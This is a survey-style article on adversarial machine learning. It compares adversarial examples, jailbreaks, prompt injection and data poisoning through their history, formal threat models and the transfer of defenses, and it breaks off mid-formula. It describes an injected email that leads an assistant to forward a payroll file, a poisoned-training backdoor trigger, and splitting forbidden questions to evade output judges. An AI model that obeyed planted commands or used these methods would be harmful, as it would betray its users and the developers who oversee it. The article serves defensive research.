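# How merging or splitting attack categories has misdirected AI security defenses

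## The four kinds of attack and the parts of a threat model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. It began with spam filters in the early 2000s and now also covers image classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. Apart from attacks that steal data or copy a model, researchers sort most attacks into four kinds: adversarial examples, jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. These labels affect practical decisions. A team that treats two different attacks as the same problem will tend to reuse a defense and the tests that came with it. If it instead treats one problem as two, it may never read the relevant research published under the other label.

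A single hypothetical system can be vulnerable to all four kinds of attack. A company gives its employees an email assistant built on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The assistant filters out spam, answers its owner's questions, and reads incoming mail to summarize it or act on it. Every week the company retrains the assistant on mail that employees labeled as spam or legitimate.

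An adversarial example is an input altered at run time so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. For example, a spammer rewords an advertisement until the filter lets it through, but any person reading the message would still call it spam.

The owner wants material that the developer trained the model to refuse, and after some attempts finds a jailbreak, an input phrased so that the model produces the material anyway.

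Prompt injection is attacker-written text that a model obeys instead of the instructions of the application or its user. For example, a stranger sends an email containing a line that tells an AI assistant to forward the payroll file to an outside address. When the assistant's owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the line and sends the file. This injection is indirect because the attacker planted the text in content the system reads. In direct injection, the user types the text.

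The slowest attack works through the weekly retraining. An attacker gets a batch of messages into the training set that all contain the same unusual phrase and are labeled legitimate. From then on, the filter passes any message containing that phrase. Tampering with training data to change a model's later behavior is called data poisoning. When the new behavior appears only when a chosen trigger is present, as it does here, the attacker has planted a backdoor.

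### What a language model reads

The payroll theft depends on how text reaches a language model. The application joins text from several sources into one string. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for and which tools it may use. The user message is what the owner typed. Retrieved data is everything the application fetched, which for this assistant means other people's emails. Software then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the next token from the entire sequence, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

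Developers insert special tokens to mark where each part begins, and they train models to give the parts different weight. But the markers are in the same sequence as everything else, and models learn how to treat them from examples, so a model can fail to follow them. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a cruder method that programmers used with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. A translation service, for example, added the customer's text to the end of a fixed instruction. One GPT-3 variant accepted the instruction and the input as separate fields, but text in the input field could still override the instruction.

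Willison has since reported an experiment on how newer models tell the parts apart. Researchers took attack texts that imitated the style a model associates with a particular speaker, and reworded them to remove that style while keeping the meaning. The average attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, fell from 61% to 10%. Models apparently identify the speaker partly by the style of the text, not by the markers alone.

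### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and of whose interests the defense protects. Without one, "this defense works" has no definite meaning, because the same filter may stop a spammer who guesses at words but fail against one who has a copy of the filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field's first decade, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and divides capability into the data an attacker can reach and the changes an attacker can make to it. Comparing the four attacks also requires identifying the victim.

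The goal is the failure the attacker wants to cause. Security engineers call it an integrity violation when the system errs in the attacker's favor but otherwise runs normally, an availability violation when the system stops being useful to the people it serves, and a privacy violation when the attacker steals information. Spam filters show why the distinction matters. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes a hypothetical contractor who wants a customer's filter to block competitors' bids, not to let spam through. The contractor sends the customer spam full of the competitors' names and products, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In the paper's simulation, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in a target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, although this took 300 attack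 messages against an inbox of 5,000.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system, in a white-box attack, to only what they can learn by sending inputs and watching what comes back, in a black-box attack. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks from complete ignorance. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows at least that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. This part of the threat model also covers whether the attacker knows about the defense. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat, while a static test only replays a fixed list of known attacks.

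Access is where the attacker can interact with the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists control over the training data, its labels, the model, the model's source code and the inputs it receives in use, as well as the ability to send queries. According to the taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks on classifiers that need control over both training data and run-time inputs, because the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and present it later. Access can also be partial. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write the body of an email but not its headers, and assumed that every attack message would enter the training set labeled as spam.

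The allowed changes are what the attacker may do to the material within reach. For inputs, researchers call the permitted alterations the perturbation set. Image researchers often let each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. A spammer can change much more but has to keep the advertisement readable, and a malware author has to keep the program working. An adversarial example doesn't have to be as close to the original as possible. Many people assume it does, a misconception that Biggio and Roli trace to early image studies, in which researchers looked for the smallest effective change because they were measuring how unstable neural networks were. A real attacker has no reason to keep the change small and will alter the input as much as the limits allow.

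Older frameworks treated the victim as part of the attacker's goal. This causes few problems for a spam filter, which protects users from outside spammers. With a language model, however, the user may be the person the defense has to stop. The table applies these headings to the email assistant. It omits knowledge because any of the four attackers may know much or little.

| Attack | Attacker | Goal | Access | Allowed changes | Victim |
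|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Spammer | Get an advertisement past the filter | Sends mail | Any rewording that keeps the advertisement readable | The owner |
| Jailbreak | The owner | Obtain material the model should refuse | Types to the assistant | Any text | The developer, and anyone the material could harm |
| Prompt injection | A stranger | Have the assistant carry out a command | Sends mail | Any text | The owner and the company |
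| Data poisoning | Anyone whose mail reaches the training set | Plant a trigger for later use | Sends mail that the company trains on | Usually a small share of the training messages | Everyone who relies on the retrained filter |

Three of the four attackers send an email, so a defender who sorted attacks by entry point would group those three together. Sorting by victim would separate the jailbreak from the other attacks, and sorting by when the attack happens would separate the poisoning.

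### Where the names came from

Different communities named the categories over about two decades, each for its own reasons, which explains much of the overlap between them.

Adversarial examples existed before they had a name. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past the simple filters of the day without making it harder to read. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013 while studying what image-recognition networks had learned, not security. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip a network's answer. They expected it to visibly alter the background or the shape of the object, but people could barely see the changes they found.

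The study of poisoning began in learning theory. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, credit the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with opening the subject in 1985, and they studied how large a share of corrupted examples a learning algorithm can tolerate. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. They were concerned with ordinary faults, such as an unreliable teacher or a faulty transmission line, but assumed malice to avoid making any milder assumption about the errors.

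By 2006, spam fighters were using "poisoning" loosely. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published attacks on statistical spam filters and found that the term covered two different things. In what he called type I attacks, spammers add innocent words to a message so that it gets delivered. In type II attacks, they corrupt the filter's word statistics so that it starts throwing away legitimate mail. A type I attack would now be called an adversarial example, and a type II attack would be called data poisoning.

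The term "jailbreak" came from users, and at first a prompt counted as a jailbreak if they called it one. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) traces the word to unlocking iPhones to install unapproved apps, and describes a hobby scene in which a student ran a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people sharing them had tagged them that way. Three human labelers checked 400 prompts and largely agreed with the tags.

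On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 following instructions in text it had been asked to translate. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with a long-known attack on databases. The weakness had already appeared under another heading. The AI security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble's citation for the discovery is *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which appeared one week before Willison's post. That paper used the vocabulary of image attacks, with small perturbations and a loss of classification quality. The researcher Kai Greshake introduced the indirect form in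 2023, according to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024).

The new names began to overlap in meaning almost at once. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) records that bloggers soon used "jailbreak" for what others called prompt injection, and Shen and colleagues list prompt injection as one of several jailbreaking techniques. By March 2024, Willison (2024) was protesting that the two are different, and the dispute is still unsettled.

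### Merging, splitting and transfer

Merging means treating two attack categories as one problem, so that one defense or test has to cover both. Splitting means treating one problem as two, each with its own defenses, tests and often researchers. Either can be the right choice, but both have sometimes misdirected defenses.

Spam fighters used "poisoning" both for rewording spam to get past a filter and for corrupting the filter's training data, an early case in which merging attack categories carried a practical risk. Graham-Cumming's review ended with advice to retrain filters regularly, partly because a 2005 study had found that retraining stopped reworded spam even when some of the new training data was tainted. Two years after the review, Nelson and colleagues used retraining to attack a filter. With control of 1% of the training messages, about 100 in 10,000, their attacker made the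 filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much data the attacker added, since each attack message contained a whole dictionary. At 2%, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. Even so, retraining protected filters against one kind of "poisoning" while exposing them to the other, and the shared name made that harder to notice. Specialists still confuse the two kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues list Kearns and Li's work among the early attacks on running models, though it concerns corrupted training examples.

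The harm from splitting came after 2013. Biggio and Roli complain that researchers on deep networks took adversarial examples for a new discovery and spent years rediscovering what people working on spam and malware already knew. Attackers broke distillation, a defense for image networks, by practicing on a stand-in model, a method the older literature had already described. Biggio and Roli had worked on that method themselves, so they have a stake in the claim, but the dates support it. Other splits have done little harm. Learning theorists now separate "malicious" noise, where chance decides which training examples the adversary may corrupt, from "nasty" noise, where the adversary picks them. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly examine whether the distinction matters for efficient algorithms, a check that few practical splits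 have had.

Arguments about merging attack categories often depend on whether a defense "transfers", but the word has more than one meaning. In most of the literature, transferability describes attacks, where an adversarial example built against one model often fools another. Applied to defenses, it means that something developed for one attack category also works against another, whether that is a technique, a result or a way of testing.

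A defense technique is a procedure. In adversarial training, for example, developers add attack inputs, paired with the correct answers, to the training data. Researchers devised adversarial training for image classifiers, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a version of it among the standard defenses for language models. This shows that the procedure carried over, but not how well it works on language models.

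A robustness result is a finding about how much attack a system withstands. For example, some image defenses come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. That guarantee is useless to the owner of the email assistant, because the payroll message is an email with a command in it rather than a slightly altered copy of a harmless message, so there is no change to measure.

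A testing method can apply in a new setting even when the attack technique and the result do not. Vassilev and colleagues describe a group that designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defenses for image classifiers and got past all of them. The group concluded that researchers must test a defense against an attacker who knows about it, a lesson that also applies to systems that don't process images.

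So whether two attacks count as the same kind depends on the purpose of the classification. A company choosing a defense for its email assistant, a researcher designing a test of that defense and a vendor quoting a success rate may each need to define the categories differently.

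## Whether the formal threat models differ

Researchers often write an attack as an optimization problem, where the attacker searches a set of allowed choices for the one that does the most damage. To write the formula, they have to state what the attacker may choose and what counts as a successful attack. Writing all four attacks in the same notation makes it easier to see which differences between them are only settings and which affect a defense.

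### Four problems in one notation

Let $f_\theta$ be the model and $f_\theta(x)$ its output for an input $x$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts.

An adversarial example starts from an input $x$ whose right answer $y$ is already known. The attacker looks for an altered version $x'$:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),\, y)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets further from $y$. For images, the perturbation set $B(x)$ usually contains every picture whose color values each differ from those of $x$ by at most some limit $\varepsilon$, such as 8 steps out of 255. Testers draw the starting image at random from ordinary data, so the attacker doesn't choose it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defenses used roughly these rules.

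For a jailbreak, the model reads a system prompt $s$ and a user message $u$, and the attacker writes the whole user message:

$$\max_{u \in V^{\ast}} \Pr\left[J(f_\theta(s, u)) = 1\right]$$

$V$ is the vocabulary of tokens, and $V^{\ast}$ is the set of all token sequences of any length. $J$ is a judge, a rule that returns 1 if the output violates the developer's policy and 0 if it doesn't. The formula includes the probability $\Pr$ because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. The formula has no starting input and no $y$. An attacker who wants one particular forbidden answer needs a narrower judge, but may still write any prompt.

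Prompt injection adds a third part to what the model reads, the retrieved data $d$. The system prompt and the user's request stay as their authors wrote them, and the attacker chooses a text $z$, at most $k$ tokens long, that ends up inside the data:

$$\max_{z \in V^{k}} \Pr\left[J(s, u, f_\theta(s, u, d + z)) = 1\right]$$

This formula simplifies the one that *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses for a taxonomy of injections. The original also covers direct injection, where the attacker's text is in $u$. The judge now has to read $s$ and $u$ as well as the output. If the email assistant forwards the payroll file, that is ordinary work if its owner asked it to, but theft if the owner asked for a summary of the morning's mail. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) restricts the attacker further, to inserting text at one place without changing the original content, so the assistant still has everything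 it needs to do the job properly.

In data poisoning the attacker writes before the final model exists. Let $D$ be the clean training data and $P$ the attacker's examples, at most $m$ of them:

$$\max_{|P| \le m}\ \Pr_{x \sim T}\left[J(x, f_{\theta(P)}(x)) = 1\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \cup P} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The part after "where" is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss over all the examples, including the poisoned ones. The part before "where" measures the attacker's success on inputs from a target set $T$. For the backdoor in the spam filter, $T$ is the set of spam messages that contain the trigger phrase, and $J$ returns 1 when the filter lets one through. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. The attacker has to train a whole model on a candidate $P$ to find out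 exactly how good it is.

### What a bound on the attacker provides

Researchers describe the adversarial-example attacker as bounded and the attackers of language models as unbounded. Despite these labels, the image attacker has more inputs to choose from than a language-model attacker limited to prompts of moderate length.

A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. With a limit of 8 steps, each number can rise or fall by up to 8 or stay the same, which makes 17 possibilities. The perturbation set therefore holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$, though it holds fewer if some values are already close to the darkest or brightest setting. For comparison, Damianakis and Psounis count $10^{250}$ prompts of 50 tokens that an attacker can write with a vocabulary of 100,000. A prompt would have to be about 756 tokens long before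 the possible prompts outnumbered the images in the perturbation set.

Nobody can search either set exhaustively, but the right answer is known for every image in the image set. If the original shows a cat, all $10^{3780}$ variants show a cat, because changes that small don't turn a cat into anything else. Adversarial training relies on this, because it lets a program generate millions of attack images and label each one correctly without asking a person. Defenses that come with a proof rely on it too. They prove that the model's answer stays the same throughout the set, which would be a defect if the right answer changed somewhere inside it.

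*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that dropped the bound. Attackers could submit any image that unmistakably showed either a bird or a bicycle, and the defending model had to answer correctly or abstain. Since the attacker no longer started from a labeled picture, no program could tell whether a submission was valid. A panel of people would have to look at every image, and an attack would count only if they all agreed on what it showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. Because this review took so much labor, the organizers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. They had also picked a task on which people reliably agree, whereas people disagree much more about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

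Limiting the number of edits would not solve the problem for text, because even a one-word edit, such as adding "not" to a sentence, can reverse the right answer.

### Why the small-change model was only a proxy

Having a known answer made the problem less realistic. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they could submit, then looked for a real product that each kind might attack.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
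|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | They found none |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that wouldn't look suspicious to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
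| Anything at all | A thief's attempt to unlock a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

The first row matches the standard rules most closely, and it is the only one without an example, since even an attacker who benefits from stealth can fall back on a visible change. Viewers of the pirated match are even on the attacker's side and will put up with a bad picture. Papers on defenses often motivated their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers have to handle missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind.

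The usual measures of distance between images are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it produces a large measured distance. Two images can also be the same measured distance from an original even though one looks nearly identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

The perturbation set was a convenient substitute for "anything that still shows the same thing". Rando and colleagues defend this substitute as a necessary but not sufficient test of robustness, because a model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against a less restricted attacker. They add that a shared test lets researchers compare methods. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that reads ordinary stop signs less accurately in exchange for resisting invisible changes. The two positions are compatible,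 but a company choosing a defense should remember the second, because its own system would lose the accuracy.

In this scheme, a jailbreak belongs in the last row, where the attacker's input has no bound. An injection belongs there too, unless a person will see the planted text, in which case it can't look suspicious. Attackers with unbounded inputs were therefore not new when language models arrived. But when a thief tries to fool a face recognition system, everyone agrees that the thief is not the owner, however strange the input. With a language model, the input is unbounded and researchers also have no agreed correct answer.

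### Five points of comparison

| | Adversarial example | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | The input itself | The user message | Usually one place in the retrieved data | The training data |
| What bounds the changes | A perturbation set around a given input | At most a length limit | The location and length of the text, but not its wording | The number of examples, and sometimes how far each may differ from a clean one |
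| Whether the right answer depends on the input | Yes, and it is known in advance | No, the policy is the same for every prompt | Yes, it depends on the system prompt and the user's request | Yes, it is what a cleanly trained model should have answered |
| Whose intent is authoritative | The operator who defined the labels | The developer, against the user | The developer and the user, against a third party | The developer who chose the training task |
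| Whether training lies between attack and effect | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these differences are only settings. The size of $\varepsilon$, the length $k$, the number $m$ and the attacker's knowledge of $\theta$ all affect how often an attack succeeds, but changing them doesn't turn one kind of attack into another. For the attacker, where they write is nearly a setting too. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), automated searches for effective injections extend techniques developed for jailbreaks. The search program must be given the tokens it may edit and the target output, but otherwise works in much the same way.

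Which input the attacker writes matters more to the defender. In indirect injection the attacker can't change $u$, so a defense can treat the owner's request as an accurate statement of what the owner wants and check the assistant's actions against it. This doesn't work against a jailbreak, where the request is the attack. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Models to Services*, where they write that research on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while research on injection assumes a benign user and a malicious third party. Direct injection falls between the two. The attacker writes $u$, as in a jailbreak, so the formulas differ only in whether $J$ enforces the application's instructions or the developer's general policy.

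The notation separates $s$, $u$ and $d$, but Zhou and colleagues note that current models do not enforce the boundaries between them. The owner's request is trustworthy because of who typed it, but the model may not give it priority.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples because whether a chatbot's output is acceptable doesn't depend on the input. An image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the prompt. A filter could therefore inspect outputs and ignore prompts. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and assemble the answers afterward. No single output then violates the policy, so a judge that reads one output at a time will miss the attack. This weakens the argument, but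 an output filter still has a simpler job than an injection filter, which can't classify anything without the user's request.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful prompt injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the model treats the injected text as an instruction, and it aims for a system that never follows instructions found in data. *AlignSentinel* (2026) objects that detectors built on that idea block legitimate content, because they flag instructions that are consistent with the higher-priority instruction as well as those that conflict with it. *On Task, Off Track* similarly allows retrieved content to guide a task but not to authorize a departure from it.

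Suppose the assistant's owner says, "Do what IT asks in this morning's email," and the assistant does. This violates the strict rule, because the assistant followed instructions in data, but it is correct behavior under the other two. Researchers who use the same formula can therefore mean different things by $J$, and their attack success rates aren't comparable until someone checks which meaning each used. The strict rule is easier to test and enforce, but it forbids some things that people want an assistant to do.

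Poisoning differs most for the defender because training comes between the attack and its effect. In that interval, the developer can inspect the data, use a learning method that gives less weight to odd examples, or test the finished model before anyone relies on it. None of the other three attacks leaves such an interval. But the damage from poisoning outlasts the attack. A filter that has learned from poisoned messages stays corrupted after they are deleted, whereas deleting the payroll email removes the injection. Gilmer and colleagues add that poisoning is specific to systems that learn. A reworded advertisement can fool a spam filter written entirely by hand, but such a filter has no training data to corrupt.

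For language models, the interval between poisoning and its effect is longer and harder to study. Developers train these models in stages, and Rando and colleagues note that a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. Researchers can rarely compare the largest poisoned models with otherwise identical clean ones, because one training run can cost millions of dollars.

### Whether the older scheme has room for language models

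Long before chatbots, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave a general classification of attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which look for weaknesses in the trained system without altering training. Security violation separates integrity attacks, here meaning that hostile input gets through, from availability attacks. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any failure. The paper's running example was a network intrusion detector that labels traffic as normal or hostile.

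The scheme handles spam filters well. Its expanded version, in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), classifies a spammer's rewording of an advertisement as an exploratory integrity attack. If the spammer first sends innocent messages containing the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to trust those words, that is a causative integrity attack.

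A jailbreak fits the taxonomy if the model is treated as a gatekeeper that sorts requests into those it answers and those it refuses. The attack is then exploratory, and an answered forbidden request counts as hostile input getting through. Refusals of harmless requests correspond to the other half of the axis. But this treatment ignores the content of the answer. Rando and colleagues observe that many tests count anything other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, including replies that would be of no use to a criminal. It also obscures that the attacker is the customer. Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as attacker goals for generative systems, and add a fourth, "misuse enablement", for people who get around restrictions imposed by the system's owner, presumably because jailbreaks did not fit comfortably under the other three.

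Prompt injection fits the 2010 paper's threat model worse. The paper assigns a cost to each combination of an input, the label the model gave it and its true label, and assumes that the defender can somehow find out the true label. It is hard to say what the payroll email's true label would be. "Contains a command" would not distinguish it from the email from IT, which also contains one. The label depends on both the email and the owner's request, but the scheme doesn't include the request. The violation axis also has only two values, and neither is confidentiality, which stealing a payroll file breaches. Adding values to the axis would do little to distinguish indirect injection from other attacks, because Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity and privacy.

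The influence axis holds up best, and it also led most directly to defenses. The 2006 paper proposed countering causative attacks with regularization, which penalizes complicated rules to limit how much a few strange examples can change the model, and countering exploratory attacks by hiding information from the attacker. The paper rightly called these proposals speculative, but the basic choice between protecting the training process and protecting the running system still applies to every attack discussed here.

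### Whether the new problems are harder

Both versions of the scheme assume that someone knows the true labels. Rando and colleagues argue that the loss of such well-defined goals is one reason for slow progress. In their view, attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on classifiers, and another decade of research may achieve little.

The judge $J$ is the hardest part to define. For an image, it compares the model's answer with $y$. But "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers first searched replies for tell-tale phrases and now mostly use another language model to judge them. It is also unclear which prompts should count as attacks. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will get a harmful output but has not found a new weakness.

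Attacks on text are harder to search for than attacks on images. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can calculate which way to change each number to raise the model's loss, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. Words can't be changed in small steps, so automated searches over text are inefficient, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger jailbreaks by hand. This hurts defenders too, because a developer who can't generate the worst attacks automatically can't train against them and has to rely on known ones.

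The judge models used to evaluate defenses make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. If a defense filters outputs with something similar to the judge, the two tend to miss the same cases, so the defense can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also update their models without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test.

In a table of seven such difficulties, Rando and colleagues mark the same six as applying to both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their discussion, however, makes injection seem easier to evaluate, because the attacker's goal is often concrete, such as getting an email sent, and a good simulated environment can check whether the email went out. The hard part is building an environment realistic enough to be worth testing in. The table therefore merges two problems that a tester should keep apart, since scoring a jailbreak requires a judgment about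 content, while an injection can sometimes be scored just by checking the log.

Rando and colleagues answer several objections besides the one about jailbreaks being easier to stop:

- Some researchers say the work looks harder because the field has finally turned to real attackers. It could have invented toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a short prefix, and chose not to.
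- Others say that layers of filters, along with some secrecy about how they work, may reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but warn that it also keeps outsiders from testing the system properly.
- A common view is that newer models are simply harder to attack. They reply that this is progress on average, whereas the worst case has barely moved, and most models still produce harmful output under attack.

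The first objection is fair, given the field's history. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues faulted the field for studying a precise problem that matched no real attacker. Many researchers have since turned to real attackers and are now criticized for studying imprecise problems. Rando and colleagues suggest that authors state which purpose a paper serves. Showing that a deployed system can cause serious harm is worthwhile even if "harm" stays vague. Work meant to advance scientific understanding should address a smaller problem with a definite answer.

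### One template for all four

It is easy to write a single formula that covers all four attacks:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \Pr\left[J(c(a), f_{\theta(a)}(c(a))) = 1\right]$$

Here $a$ is everything the attacker writes, $A$ is the set of things the attacker is allowed to write, $c(a)$ is what the model reads at run time and $\theta(a)$ is the model's parameters after training. If $a$ doesn't affect $\theta$, the formula describes an adversarial example, a jailbreak or an injection, depending on $A$ and $J$. If $a$ affects only $\theta$, the formula describes plain poisoning. A backdoor attacker affects both $c$ and $\theta$. But the formula fits nearly any attack on a model, so two attacks won't necessarily share a defense just because they both fit it.

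Deriving one attack's formula from another's can also mislead. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group poisoning and jailbreaks together as attacks that run from data to model. They derive jailbreaks from the two-level poisoning problem as a special case in which the parameters stay fixed. This removes the training step, which gave the defender of a poisoned model time to act. Their jailbreak formula also requires the attacker's prompts to resemble harmless ones, a stealth condition like the one for poisoned data. Real jailbreakers often don't need stealth, and Rando and colleagues note that automated searches typically produce gibberish. The survey puts adversarial examples in a different group and mostly leaves them out, although both they and jailbreaks involve searching for a run-time input to a fixed model.

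In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define security as a game, as cryptographers do, with settings for whether the attacker can tamper with training, tamper with run-time input, or see the model. A rule $\phi$ decides whether an output is acceptable. They concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system, so the hardest part of the problem, specifying $\phi$, remains unsolved.

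However, $\phi$ can combine several requirements, and Villa and colleagues prove that a designer can handle these in separate modules and then combine the results. For the email assistant, no program can fully check the requirement "write a good summary", but one can check "never send a file to an outside address unless the owner has confirmed it". Enforcing that second requirement would have stopped the payroll theft however the attacker had worded the email.

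## Which defenses for adversarial examples carried over to jailbreaks

Researchers who began defending chatbots in 2023 could borrow from ten years of work on image classifiers, and they had a simple argument for doing so. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are both inputs someone chose to make a trained network fail. The failures presumably share a cause, since networks behave well on inputs like their training data and unpredictably on others. A defense that hardens a network against one attack should therefore harden it against the other.

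The description of the inputs is correct, because in both attacks the model stays fixed while the attacker searches for an input. The common cause is more doubtful. Rando and colleagues note that researchers still don't fully understand why image classifiers are vulnerable, and jailbreaks may have a cause that doesn't apply to a classifier trained only to name the object in a picture. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) repeats the widely held explanation that chatbots are vulnerable because developers train them both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and these aims conflict.

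Researchers built the image defenses around a perturbation set in which every input has the same known answer. Jailbreaks have no such set, so each borrowed defense needed a substitute, and its success depended largely on that substitute. There was also less to borrow than one might expect from the number of papers, since even resistance to tiny pixel changes remains largely unsolved, according to Rando and colleagues.

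### Adversarial training

The standard form of adversarial training for images comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017). It puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),\, y)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the search for the most damaging image within the perturbation set. The developer then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answer $y$ on that image, and repeats this for the rest of the training data. If the search reliably finds something close to the worst image, a model that does well in training will have few images left in the set that still fool it.

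Neither the set nor the reliable search exists for prompts. In the simplest text version, developers therefore skip the search. They collect jailbreaks that worked, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. This protects the model against attacks that resemble the ones collected. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The attacks' average success rate was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini. The team tentatively attributes the lower rates to several changes in training, including repeated rounds in which experts attack a model and the weaknesses they find are fixed. But the improvement varied by attack. One attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while another's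 fell only from 83% to 79.5%.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested a close relative of this method on five small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave each model about 100 disguised harmful requests and trained it to respond as it would have to the undisguised versions. The defense worked well in static tests, where no attack succeeded on two of the models. It was much less reliable when the researchers trained another model to attack each defended one.

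A more mathematical version, called continuous adversarial training, brings back the perturbation set. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. Because these numbers can change in small steps, a program can search around the embeddings of a harmful request as it would around an image, and the developer can train the model to refuse throughout that region. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) develops the method further, proves a bound on how its robustness generalizes, and tests it on four attacks that append strings of tokens and two that rewrite the whole prompt.

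The bound borrowed from image defenses covers less when applied to text. Any point near a photograph is also an image that an attacker could submit. But most points near a sentence's embeddings correspond to no text, and a thorough rewording of the sentence may lie far outside the region the bound covers. Continuous training may still help against such rewordings, but the bound does not imply that it will.

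### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for images in 2019, came with a proof. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning answer has probability at least $p_A$ and no other answer has probability above $p_B$. Then no change to the image smaller than

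$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

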